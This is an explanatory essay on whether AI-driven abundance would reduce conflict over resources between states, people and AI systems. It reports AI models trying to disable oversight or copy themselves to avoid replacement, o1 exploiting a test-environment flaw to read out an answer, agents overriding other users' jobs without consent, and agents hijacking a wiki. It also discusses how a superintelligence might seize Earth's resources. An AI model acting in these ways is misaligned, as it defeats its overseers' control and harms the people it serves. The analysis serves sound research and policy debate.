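Other studies have found different effects, or none. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined the results of natural experiments from around the world and found that, on average, commodity prices made no difference to civil conflict. As in Colombia, though, the effect depended on the commodity. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for hand-mined gold and diamonds increased it. They estimated that a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee regions of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent. The farm result is less certain than the oil result. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to vary between places, the estimate for farm prices shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance.

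This pattern seems to hold for the deadliest conflicts too. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) re-examined data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and found that a typical large rise in farm prices made a civil war about 30 per cent less likely to start. An earlier study of the same data had suggested otherwise, but it updated the weight of each crop as a country's exports changed. This mixed changes in price with changes in what the country managed to export, which a looming war can disrupt. Ciccone avoided this problem by keeping the weights fixed.

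These studies are about high prices, whereas abundance is supposed to lower them. Cheap oil should make an oil region a less tempting target. But cheap coffee made Colombia more violent, because growers' wages fell with the price. If automated farms and factories greatly increased the supply of goods that poor people now produce by hand, those people could face something like the coffee crash unless they had another income.

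Whether wealth reduces conflict also depends on who can reach it. Ciccone cites research on 132 countries in which rising oil prices worsened civil conflict where the oil was on land but reduced it where the oil was offshore. Rebels can drill into a pipeline much more easily than capture a platform at sea, and the government collects revenue from both. Solar collectors in orbit would be even harder for rebels to reach, but a rival state with missiles could still hit them.

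### When does scarcity raise the incentive for war?

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models a country that sells an exhaustible resource, such as oil, to another country that could invade and take part of what is left. Whether scarcity makes invasion more attractive depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If a 10 per cent price rise makes them buy about 5 per cent less, the elasticity is about 0.5.

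With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the supply of oil quadruples its price, so the total value doubles. With an elasticity of 2, halving the supply raises the price by only 41 per cent, and the total value falls by 29 per cent. Demand for oil is inelastic, meaning that its elasticity is below 1, even over the long run, so the total value of oil rises as the supply shrinks.

Private oil companies can make matters worse in this model because each ignores how its own sales bring scarcity, and therefore war, closer. Once they expect an invasion, they sell even faster, because they would lose any oil still in the ground. A government that controlled sales could slow them down and sometimes keep the peace. But the country buying the oil would have to stay armed to get good terms, and might decide that one war would cost less than maintaining an army indefinitely.

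In one version of the model, several countries compete for the same resource, and each one's spending on arms is proportional to

e^(1 − 1/σ),

where e is the amount of the resource and σ is the elasticity. The table shows what would happen if the resource became a thousand times more plentiful.

| Elasticity of demand | Spending on arms, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | one-thousandth |
| 0.8 | about 18% |
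| 1 | unchanged |
| 1.25 | 4 times |
| 2 | 32 times |

The elasticity in this model is the inverse of the coefficient of relative risk aversion, so an elasticity of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility and an elasticity of 0.5 to a utility of −1/c, where c is consumption. Eric Drexler's argument for sharing has the same weak point, because under logarithmic utility a thousandfold expansion of resources leaves the temptation to grab them unchanged. The formula gives only the spending on arms. War never breaks out in this version of the model because the owner always offers enough to avoid an attack.

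Oil's low elasticity is therefore encouraging, but it may be a poor guide to resources that AI can use. AI data centres have kept using more electricity even though each task needs far less energy than before. New users account for some of that growth. Still, if demand for computing is elastic, making energy more plentiful could increase the incentive to fight over it.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. Chile and Bolivia had long disputed their border in the Atacama Desert without coming close to war. Around 1840, scientists showed that nitrates from the region's minerals and bird droppings made excellent fertiliser, and the desert became valuable. In 1866 the two countries agreed to divide the proceeds from the droppings equally, but they still went to war 13 years later. Chile won,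 and its government's revenue rose from 15 million pesos to 60 million between 1880 and 1890. British farmers kept buying nitrates when the price rose, which fits the theory about inelastic demand. But the case counts against expecting new technology to end resource wars, because here a discovery in chemistry made the desert worth fighting over.

### Do states fight over oil?

In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner found that since the Second World War, armed conflict was more than three times as likely between neighbouring countries when one had oil very close to the border as when neither had any. Oil far from the border made little difference. We would expect this pattern if governments considered how easily they could take the oil.

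In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding draws on a study of individual disputes to argue that countries almost never start major wars to seize oil, because doing so is rarely profitable. An invader may damage the wells, has to hold territory against resistance, faces punishment from other countries, and then needs foreign companies to invest. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the usual counterexample. Meierding thinks Saddam Hussein invaded mainly because he feared that the United States wanted to overthrow him. An international coalition drove his army out within seven months, and the retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. She accepts that countries already fighting a major war have tried to seize oil, as Germany and Japan did in the 1940s.

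Jeff Colgan, also a political scientist, has linked between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973 to oil. But he counts several ways oil can lead to war, and seizing oilfields is only one of them. Oil money can also pay for an aggressive leader's army and buy enough support at home for the leader to stay in power after a defeat. Colgan and Meierding therefore disagree less than they seem to. The border study doesn't contradict Meierding either, because it counts clashes much smaller than a war.

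Colgan's point about revenue is more worrying for an age of abundance. Even if nobody wanted to steal automated factories, a government that owned them could pay for a war without asking taxpayers.

### Does conquest still pay?

In 1910 the journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest had become futile because an invasion would destroy the credit and trade that modern wealth depended on. The First World War began four years later. Angell had never said that war was impossible, and the war did impoverish most of those who fought it, but it showed that governments may fight even when they have little to gain.

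The political scientist Stephen Brooks updated the argument in *Producing Security* (2005). Companies now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of the supply chain. An army that seized Taiwan's chip factories, for instance, would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers willing to work for it.

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) had already given the best reply. Ruthless occupiers can extract a great deal from an industrial economy, partly because they can use its railways and tax offices. At the height of its occupation of France, Nazi Germany was taking well over a third of the country's output. Skilled people can emigrate or work slowly, but most need to keep earning to feed their families.

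Automation would probably make conquest more profitable again. Robots do not emigrate or go on strike, so an invader could exploit an automated factory more as it would an oilfield than a software company. A region that made its own chips and robots would also be worth more to an invader than one that relied on a global supply chain. Factory owners might deter some invaders by having the machines erase their software if they lost contact with their owners, but this would not deter an invader who wanted the land.

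### What happened when new territory opened?

The European seizure of the Americas is the closest historical parallel to a sudden expansion of the resource base. The historian Walter Prescott Webb estimated that overseas conquests gave western Europeans more than five times as much land per person. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the new lands, but France, England and the Netherlands had no part in the deal and ignored it. Europeans fought one another over American land, silver and sugar for most of the next three centuries. The Seven Years' War began with a skirmish in western Pennsylvania and spread as far as India and the Philippines.

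The land also belonged to other people. By one estimate, the population of the Americas fell from about 60 million in 1492 to 6 million in 1600, mostly because of European diseases, but also because of war and forced labour. Slave traders then shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic to work there. Europe as a whole gained enormously, but this was far from a Pareto improvement.

Antarctica, by contrast, had nobody to displace. Seven countries had claimed parts of it by the 1940s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired machine guns over the heads of a British party trying to land. Seven years later, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It froze the claims, banned military bases and let each country inspect the others' stations. A later agreement banned mining.

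The Antarctic Treaty has worked well, but countries have had little reason to break it. Working in Antarctica is extremely expensive, and nobody has found a deposit there that would be profitable to mine. The superpowers mostly wanted to keep each other's weapons out, and a shared ban did that more cheaply than a race to build bases would have.

Countries can become less willing to share a resource when profit seems closer, as the deep seabed shows. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that its minerals should belong to all humanity, and a 1982 convention adopted the idea. The same convention gave coastal states the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, where most of the fish and offshore oil are, so governments shared only what nobody could yet use. The United States never joined, largely because of the mining rules. In April 2025, with demand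 for battery metals growing, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, without waiting for the international body that the convention had set up.

Countries have sometimes divided valuable territory peacefully. After the Dutch found an enormous gas field in 1959, governments around the North Sea expected more gas and oil offshore. Britain and Norway agreed in 1965 to split the seabed along a line midway between their coasts, four years before Norway's first large oilfield was discovered. When a gas field turned out to lie across the line, they shared it. Both were in NATO, so neither feared that the other would spend its oil money on an invasion. They also didn't know in 1965 which of them would gain more from the split.

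Space is uninhabited, like Antarctica, and offers vast wealth to anyone who can use it, as the Americas did. Ideally, countries would divide that wealth by agreement, as they did in the North Sea, but the countries most able to reach space first are rivals, and one already has a large lead.

### How far does the record carry over?

The price changes in these studies were never more than a few hundred per cent, and they happened within economies that otherwise stayed much the same, so nobody can tell from them how people would respond to a thousandfold rise in resources. The longest test is economic growth. World output roughly quadrupled between 1820 and 1913, and two world wars followed. Output has grown more than tenfold since 1950 without a war between the great powers on a similar scale, but nuclear weapons arrived just before then, so it is hard to say how much of the peace is due to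 growth.

The evidence on wages may carry over in an unwelcome direction. Dube and Vargas use a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which people choose between working and looting until neither pays better than the other. Their equations reduce to

(S / Lₛ) × (L + rK / w) = 1,

where L is the number of people, Lₛ the number who loot, S the share of output they take, w the wage and rK the total income from capital. If capital earns more relative to wages, the second bracket grows, so S/Lₛ, the share that each looter takes, must shrink. Since looting has diminishing returns, that happens only if more people loot.

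Suppose that when 1 per cent of people loot, they take 1 per cent of output, and that taking twice as much requires four times as many looters. If income from capital is half of what everyone could earn in wages, about 2 per cent of people loot. If it is twice what they could earn, 9 per cent do. Full automation would push the ratio of capital income to potential wages far higher, because nearly all income would come from machines and human work would be worth little. People could still have a reason to keep the peace if they received income from something other than a wage and would lose it by fighting.

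In the model, looting takes human labour and nobody gets better at stopping it. Machines could guard the wealth, which might make a rebellion by people without machines hopeless. Machines could also do the fighting, and a government that did not have to send its citizens to die would lose one of the strongest reasons to avoid a war.

Sending robots to war would still mean giving up production. In an economy that doubled every year, a robot that spent three years at war could have become eight robots by staying in production. That is a much larger loss than the wages a human army gives up, although captured factories would multiply just as quickly, so a short, successful war could still bring a net gain. Once growth stopped, robots could build no more robots without taking energy from someone else, so sending them to fight would sacrifice very little.

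## Would AI systems compete with people for the same resources?

An AI with open-ended goals of its own would probably compete with people for resources, starting on Earth, where energy and materials are easiest to reach. Space has so much more of both that the AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, but it would still need a reason to do so, such as some concern for people or a profit from dealing with them. In Eric Drexler's argument for sharing, both parties are companies or governments that own machines. Machines with their own goals would be a third party, and nobody knows how they would value a thousandfold expansion of resources.

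An AI that did only what its owner asked would be another tool in the competition between human powers. The harder case is an AI whose goals differ from everyone's.

### Why most goals call for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will have "drives", tendencies that appear unless its designers counteract them. In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess, which would have a reason to resist being unplugged, because it could then no longer play, and to break into other people's computers, because more computers would help it play. Omohundro concluded that almost every goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and usable energy, and that a system will pursue these without regard for whom it harms unless somebody builds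 in that concern.

Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, because many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep using more resources indefinitely. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to recount them, and then to build better instruments for checking the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if using resources had no downside for the AI, it would have no reason to stop.

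Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* disputes the argument, using decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve its desires, but he sees no reason to think it more likely than not that it would gather resources. One critic replied that his models include no choice that resembles gathering resources for later use. AI companies also train systems to finish long, difficult tasks rather than giving them random goals, and extra money or computing power helps with most of those tasks.

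There is stronger experimental evidence that AI systems try to preserve themselves than that they try to acquire resources. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some tried to disable their oversight mechanisms or copy themselves to other servers. The situations were artificial, and none of the models tried to take control of energy supplies.

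### Would an AI move to space and leave the Earth alone?

An online post, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, predicts that a superintelligence would drift away from the human economy to orbit and the asteroids, where it would use the far greater supply of energy and matter for purposes people would not understand. People would go back to trading with one another, and their descendants might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

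The Earth makes up only 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass, but nearly all the rest is the Sun, which would be hard to mine. The Earth accounts for about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so it would matter to a builder that wanted rock and metal.

A commenter raised a more serious objection, that anyone starting from Earth can reach Earth's resources first. Solar power on the ground also produces as much energy as was used to build and install it much sooner than solar power in orbit does, so an AI in a hurry would build on Earth first. Waste heat would not force it to leave before people died, because most machines would keep working at temperatures that people could not survive.

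The post acknowledges that separation could fail if an AI ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives, and it calls the transition "extremely dangerous". It concludes that the best policy would be never to build a superintelligence, because people would gain little from one that left and might not survive its departure. The post therefore offers little support for the hope that AI will make humanity rich.

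How much an AI would lose by holding back depends on whether it had rivals. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so an AI with no rivals that started a year late would lose only about one part in five billion of its energy. An AI racing an equal rival would lose much more, because whichever started first could take most of the new resources. Competition among AIs would therefore make the Earth most valuable when people were least able to defend it.

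### Who would pay for the sunlight?

Suppose an AI got through the transition and surrounded the Sun with collectors. To leave the Earth its daylight, it would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* against optimists who infer that the AI would not bother to take so little. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Rich people can easily afford to give away small sums, but they do so only when they care about the result.

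People might hope to pay for the light instead. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps some for Freedonian buns, each country gets the same food for less work, with Freedonia working 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But Ricardo compared trade only with not trading. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, and it might gain far more by taking Sylvania's land, as Europeans in the Americas often judged they would by taking land there.

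Each person's share of the sunlight reaching the Earth is roughly 22 megawatts. If solar panels turned a fifth of that into electricity and computers were as efficient as the human brain, one share could run more than 200,000 artificial brains. An AI would gain from leaving that sunlight to a person only if the person were worth more to it than all those artificial brains.

Yudkowsky also expects AI companies to build systems that pursue their goals relentlessly, because those are the ones that solve hard problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the computer system running the test, used it to start a new copy of the software and read out the answer. An easygoing AI would make less money for its developer and might build a more ambitious AI to do its work.

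In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a commenter offered a counterexample. HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, often takes a slow route to a victory that is already certain. Its developers rewarded it for winning and could not easily train it to win quickly. A system can therefore be skilled at a task without trying to take everything available. But a game of Hex ends with a win, after which the program has nothing more to gain.

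The best reply to Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would leave resources for people only if it cared about them, but adds that it would need to care only a little. An AI that devoted a millionth of the Sun's output to people could give them 2,200 times the sunlight that the Earth receives. Even a trillionth would be 380 terawatts, nineteen times what humanity uses now, though far too little to keep forests and oceans alive. People already spend some of their wealth on protecting weaker animals. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for being considerate, so it would be surprising if they had no regard for people.

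Even if an AI had some regard for others, it might be the wrong kind. The AI could fulfil people's stated wishes in ways that ruined their lives, or spend the small amount of energy it could have spared for people on creatures it preferred. Competition might also favour AIs that gave nothing away. Both sides are extrapolating from one highly intelligent species, humans, who run nature reserves and also slaughter tens of billions of animals a year.

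Because leaving the Earth its sunlight would take so little from an AI, even small risks could also affect its decision. Another commenter suggested that an AI might spare the Earth in case it was living in a simulation that tested how it treated its makers. If failing the test meant losing everything, a one-in-two-billion chance of being in such a simulation would be reason enough to give up the sunlight. By the same reasoning, an equally small chance that the survivors would build a rival superintelligence would be reason enough to get rid of them. The separation post accepts that the first superintelligence might interfere if people tried to build another.

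Another commenter noted that leaving a gap in the collectors would not be enough. The collectors would absorb the rest of the sunlight and radiate it as infrared, and without a shield the Earth could receive about as much energy from this infrared as it now gets from sunlight. The formula that Balbi and Lingam use for waste heat implies that doubling the energy the Earth absorbs would warm it by more than 50 °C. An AI would have to plan for people's survival, so they would be less likely to survive if it were indifferent to them.

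### When is trade better than theft?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about an AI that doesn't care about people. His model assumes that the AI wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips, and always chooses the cheapest way to get it. If a government can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then considers three cases in which the AI is too powerful to punish.

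| Case | What restrains the AI | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rival AIs | People can move to a rival's territory | Takes part of their output | Takes everything once, then loses those who flee |
| A single AI | People it has ruined produce less | Taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working | Takes everything they produce |
| An AI with one chance to steal | People produce almost nothing until it pays | Pays in advance | Ignores them, and they live at subsistence level |

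Take the second case. Suppose the AI could seize 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 10 tonnes in every later year, because people would lose the incentive to produce more. If it took a tax instead, it would get 40 tonnes every year. Theft brings in 60 tonnes more at first and 30 fewer each year after that. Thompson's condition for preferring the tax is

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is the first haul from theft, s each later one, T the yearly tax and δ the value the AI puts on a tonne next year compared with a tonne today. With these numbers, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such conditions easily, because software can live indefinitely and has a long future to consider. The worst outcome needs three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it does not care about the future.

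Thompson writes that people's welfare gets worse from case to case because each one removes a protection: first the courts, then the chance to leave, and finally the AI's long-term interest in their prosperity. The payoffs only partly fit this description, because in the last case a patient AI pays the full price, which is the best result for people anywhere in the model. People get this result by credibly threatening to live in poverty, and they have to carry out the threat if the AI has something better to do.

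Rapid growth weakens the argument from patience because an AI can use zinc it steals today to build factories that make more factories. If its industry doubles every year, a tonne today is worth two tonnes next year, so δ is one-half and theft is the better choice. If its industry doubles every two years, δ is 0.71 and the tax is slightly better. In this example, Binder's range for an automated economy therefore includes growth rates that favor theft and others that favor the tax, even for an AI that expects to live forever.

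The assumption that the AI needs human producers matters even more. If its own robots could take over the mines and extract 60 tonnes a year, it would get more in later years than the 40 tonnes it could collect in tax, and people would not be protected however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than digging up zinc. That may protect jobs for a while, but the AI could build simpler robots to do the digging. The model fits a period when AI is very powerful but still depends on human workers, which full automation would end.

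### Should AI systems own property?

Salib and Goldstein want to use that period to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may switch it off or retrain it. An AI whose goals only partly matched the company's would expect this and have a reason to resist. The company, expecting resistance, would have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

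Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack 1, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would help much, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right forever, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

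One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't be around to enforce it. Smaller deals could work, such as people supplying computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and each successful deal would give both sides more reason to protect future ones. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, and attacking while the other side stays peaceful is worth 4 to the attacker. If peace also brought trade worth 5 to each side, it would be worth 8, twice as much as attacking.

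But trade does not remove all of the danger. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0, so peace requires each side to believe that the other wants it. Ownership would also let AI systems accumulate resources legally. Just as a company can sell useful services until it owns most of a market, an AI might acquire land and power stations until it no longer needed its customers. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to moderately powerful AI, because a system that could reliably overpower humanity might have nothing to gain from a deal. They think people could stay useful for longer than many expect, even after machines surpass them at every task. Yudkowsky's point about land also applies, because a useful worker can still occupy land that is more useful than the worker's labor.

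### What if AI systems copy themselves?

The amount of resources per person also depends on the size of the population. Rich countries escaped the near-subsistence incomes that Malthus predicted because their output grew faster than their populations. Robin Hanson argues that such incomes could return with minds that run on computers, since copying software takes far less time than raising a child.

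Suppose a copy of an AI system costs $1 an hour in chips and electricity and earns $10 an hour. Its owner would profit from making another, and so would everyone else with a suitable computer. As more copies offered the same work, their earnings would fall until they barely covered the cost of running them. A thousandfold increase in energy and chips could then support about a thousand times as many copies, each with no more to spend than before.

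Drexler's case for sharing relies on each party having so much that more hardly matters. The case would be weaker for an AI that cared about the number of its copies, because it would value the billionth as much as the first. A modest advantage could then tempt it to seize more, however large the total.

Governments could limit copying by licensing the hardware, or owners could agree to limit it themselves. Any limit would have to hold nearly everywhere, since a group that ignored it would soon outnumber the groups that obeyed. If every AI had a legal right to a fixed ration of energy, an AI could double its ration by copying itself. Ordinary property rights avoid this problem, because two copies would have to divide what the original owned. People who owned chips or land could grow rich from rents, while people who lived on wages would compete with the copies.

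### How do today's agents share a budget?

Current AI agents often handle a shared resource badly without any hostile aim. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five leading models in 77 scenarios in which several users wanted more than was available. One agent acted for everybody in some scenarios, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could usually message one another.

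In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while a team of separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7 per cent. Much of the trouble was inaction: as teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an agent that overrides other users can look efficient if nobody checks how it affected them.

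Better rules often fixed these problems. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, separate Opus 5 agents found appointments for urgent patients and rebooked the displaced patients in 70.5 per cent of cases. With firmer instructions, they succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent without those instructions. In the computing task, adding a team leader helped at every team size.

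These agents had no use for the budget themselves, so their failures are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would take resources from people. The budgets were also fixed, so it is unclear how the agents would have behaved if supplies had been growing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups can fail to use extra capacity even when they share evidence that it exists. A more worrying case occurred outside the laboratory in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI agents hijacked a public wiki in Germany. Paliskara and colleagues cite the incident as a warning and add that agents that meet by chance may have no leader to keep order.

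## Could rival powers agree in advance to share the gains?

Before either knows who will build superintelligence first, two rival powers could both gain a great deal by agreeing to share the proceeds, but neither has a reliable way to hold the other to such a deal. AI might eventually provide one, if it became trustworthy enough before one side pulled far ahead. Existing treaties forbid countries from claiming territory in space but leave it unclear who may own the materials mined or the sunlight collected there.

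### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

War is wasteful, so rivals should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose A and B both want some territory, A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. From a war, A can expect 48 per cent of the territory's current value (0.6 × 0.8), and B can expect 32 per cent. Any peaceful split that gives A between 48 and 68 per cent is better for both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and gave two main reasons why rational states might still fight.

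Private information is one reason. Each government knows more than its rival does about its own strength and determination, and it may gain by exaggerating both. If A put its chance of winning at 80 per cent while B put A's chance at 40, A would demand at least 64 per cent of the territory and B at least 48, which adds up to more than the whole. AI makes such disagreements more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show how big a data centre is, but not which algorithms run inside it. But better intelligence doesn't always help. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that as Britain learned more about what Hitler wanted in the 1930s, it became more certain that it could not accommodate him.

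States also face a commitment problem, because they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal they would later gain by breaking. No court can make a great power keep an agreement, as a court can with companies that sign a contract. Powell argues that even disputes over things nobody can divide, such as a holy city, are really commitment problems. The rivals could draw lots for the city, with odds that matched their chances of winning a war, and avoid the damage of fighting one. But the loser might refuse to hand the city over.

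Promises are hardest to believe when power is shifting quickly. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will soon rise by Δ, and a war at any time would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake. B can fight now, while its chances are better, or wait and take whatever A offers later. In Powell's model, a patient B fights now if

Δ > d / (1 − d).

| Share of the value that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning that makes B attack |
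|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% or more | B never attacks |

If superintelligence would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%, B would attack unless a war destroyed at least a third of what was at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than a third, but a sabotage campaign against data centres might destroy less.

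Abundance could make the losses from an attack seem smaller. War destroys the factories and cities that exist today, while most of the resources at stake would come later. If fighting wrecked half the factories in an automated economy that doubled every year, the remaining factories could replace them in about a year. A leader who thought only about the solar system's resources, and not about the people killed, would consider that loss trivial.

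B would also get very little by waiting if A gained a decisive strategic advantage. In Powell's model, A makes concessions to B only to avoid the losses of a war, and it would lose almost nothing in a war it could win easily. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. Rivals would then have to rely on that country's goodwill, whatever it had promised beforehand.

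### What an early deal would be worth

In a Forethought paper, Fin Moorhouse works out how much two powers could gain by agreeing to share before they know who will win. His example extends Eric Drexler's argument for sharing to cases where rivals don't know which of them will be able to take everything.

In a hypothetical example, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility and agree that the odds are even. Using base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units give a utility of 4 and 1 unit gives a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as a certain 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

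Both powers can prefer an equal split even when the odds are uneven. If the United States has a chance p of winning, its gamble is worth 4p, while 5,000 units are worth about 3.70. It prefers an equal split as long as p is below 3.70/4, or about 92 per cent. China's chance is 1 − p, so it prefers an equal split as long as p is above about 8 per cent.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept (units) | Least China would accept (units) | Left to bargain over (units) |
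|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible in theory. Even if the United States had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it could give China more than 800 units, over 80 times what China has now, and still prefer the deal to the gamble.

But the room for a deal tends to shrink as the powers learn who is ahead. If they start with even odds, news in either direction reduces it. If one side leads, good news for the other can increase it, but it still shrinks on average. For instance, if the American chance is 80 per cent, there are about 8,400 units to bargain over. If a year's news were equally likely to move that chance to 70 or 90 per cent, the average would fall to about 7,700. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but Moorhouse argues that the weaker side can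 offer it enough to settle at once and still benefit.

The two powers could agree on an equal split even if both were very overconfident. Each would still prefer 5,000 units to the gamble if it thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, and would refuse only if it put its own chance above about 92 per cent. Private information is therefore a smaller obstacle here than the commitment problem. The winner of the race would have promised to give up 5,000 units, but nobody could any longer force it to do so.

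Moorhouse's result depends on what the powers value and on how badly the loser would fare. If each side had an even chance of winning, powers that valued every unit of resources equally would gain nothing from sharing except avoiding the losses from a fight. If the winner would leave the loser a tenth of the total even without an agreement, both sides would prefer an equal split only when the American chance of winning was between about 27 and 73 per cent.

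In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), Will MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence first if the United States credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. China would have to let others check that it had no rival project. It would then be fairly sure of a good outcome instead of risking a race it might lose. But this plan would shift power toward the United States, and such shifts make promises hard to believe.

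### Growing in step

The two powers could carry out a deal in small steps. Moorhouse describes an arrangement in which both grow in proportion, watch each other closely and punish small breaches. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 3 to each side, while cheating is worth 4 in the year it happens and each year of the hostility that follows is worth 1. Compared with cooperating, a cheater gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only for a government that values next year less than a third as much as this year.

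This works only if cheating is unlikely to bring a decisive victory. If a victorious cheater got 4 every year afterward, even a perfectly patient government would cheat once its chance of decisive victory passed two-thirds. Moorhouse therefore adds that each side must be able to see what the other is building, and that no single breach can be decisive. In Powell's analysis, states can bargain peacefully over territory that adds to military strength if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that shifts it a lot can start a war. Two powers sharing the asteroid belt would therefore do better to divide it gradually than to hand over half at once.

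The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check that each side kept to agreed limits on nuclear weapons. MacAskill suggests similar limits on how many chips or power stations each country could build in a year. These would be easier to monitor than limits on AI research, since better software can make the same chips far more capable without any visible change.

Fast growth would leave less time to respond to cheating. Suppose the two powers have agreed to double their output once a year, and one secretly starts doubling every six months. If the other takes three months to notice, the cheater will be 19 per cent ahead. If the agreed doubling time were 24 years, a cheater that grew twice as fast would be less than 1 per cent ahead after three months. With growth as fast as in the first case, inspectors would have to work many times faster than today's, and governments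 would have to act on their reports within weeks.

A deal that holds for years can also make its collapse more dangerous. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A related plan would freeze AI's abilities but let chip factories expand slowly. One commenter objected that if the freeze ended, AI developers would have far more chips than when it began, and the race would go much faster. They would rather reduce the number of chips and ban research into better ones, so that anyone who broke the deal would need a long time to benefit.

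Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the powers have less reason to cheat than this suggests. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that a country racing towards it would therefore invite a pre-emptive attack and might lose control of what it built. Success could also give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, so each mainly needs reassurance that the other will. They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

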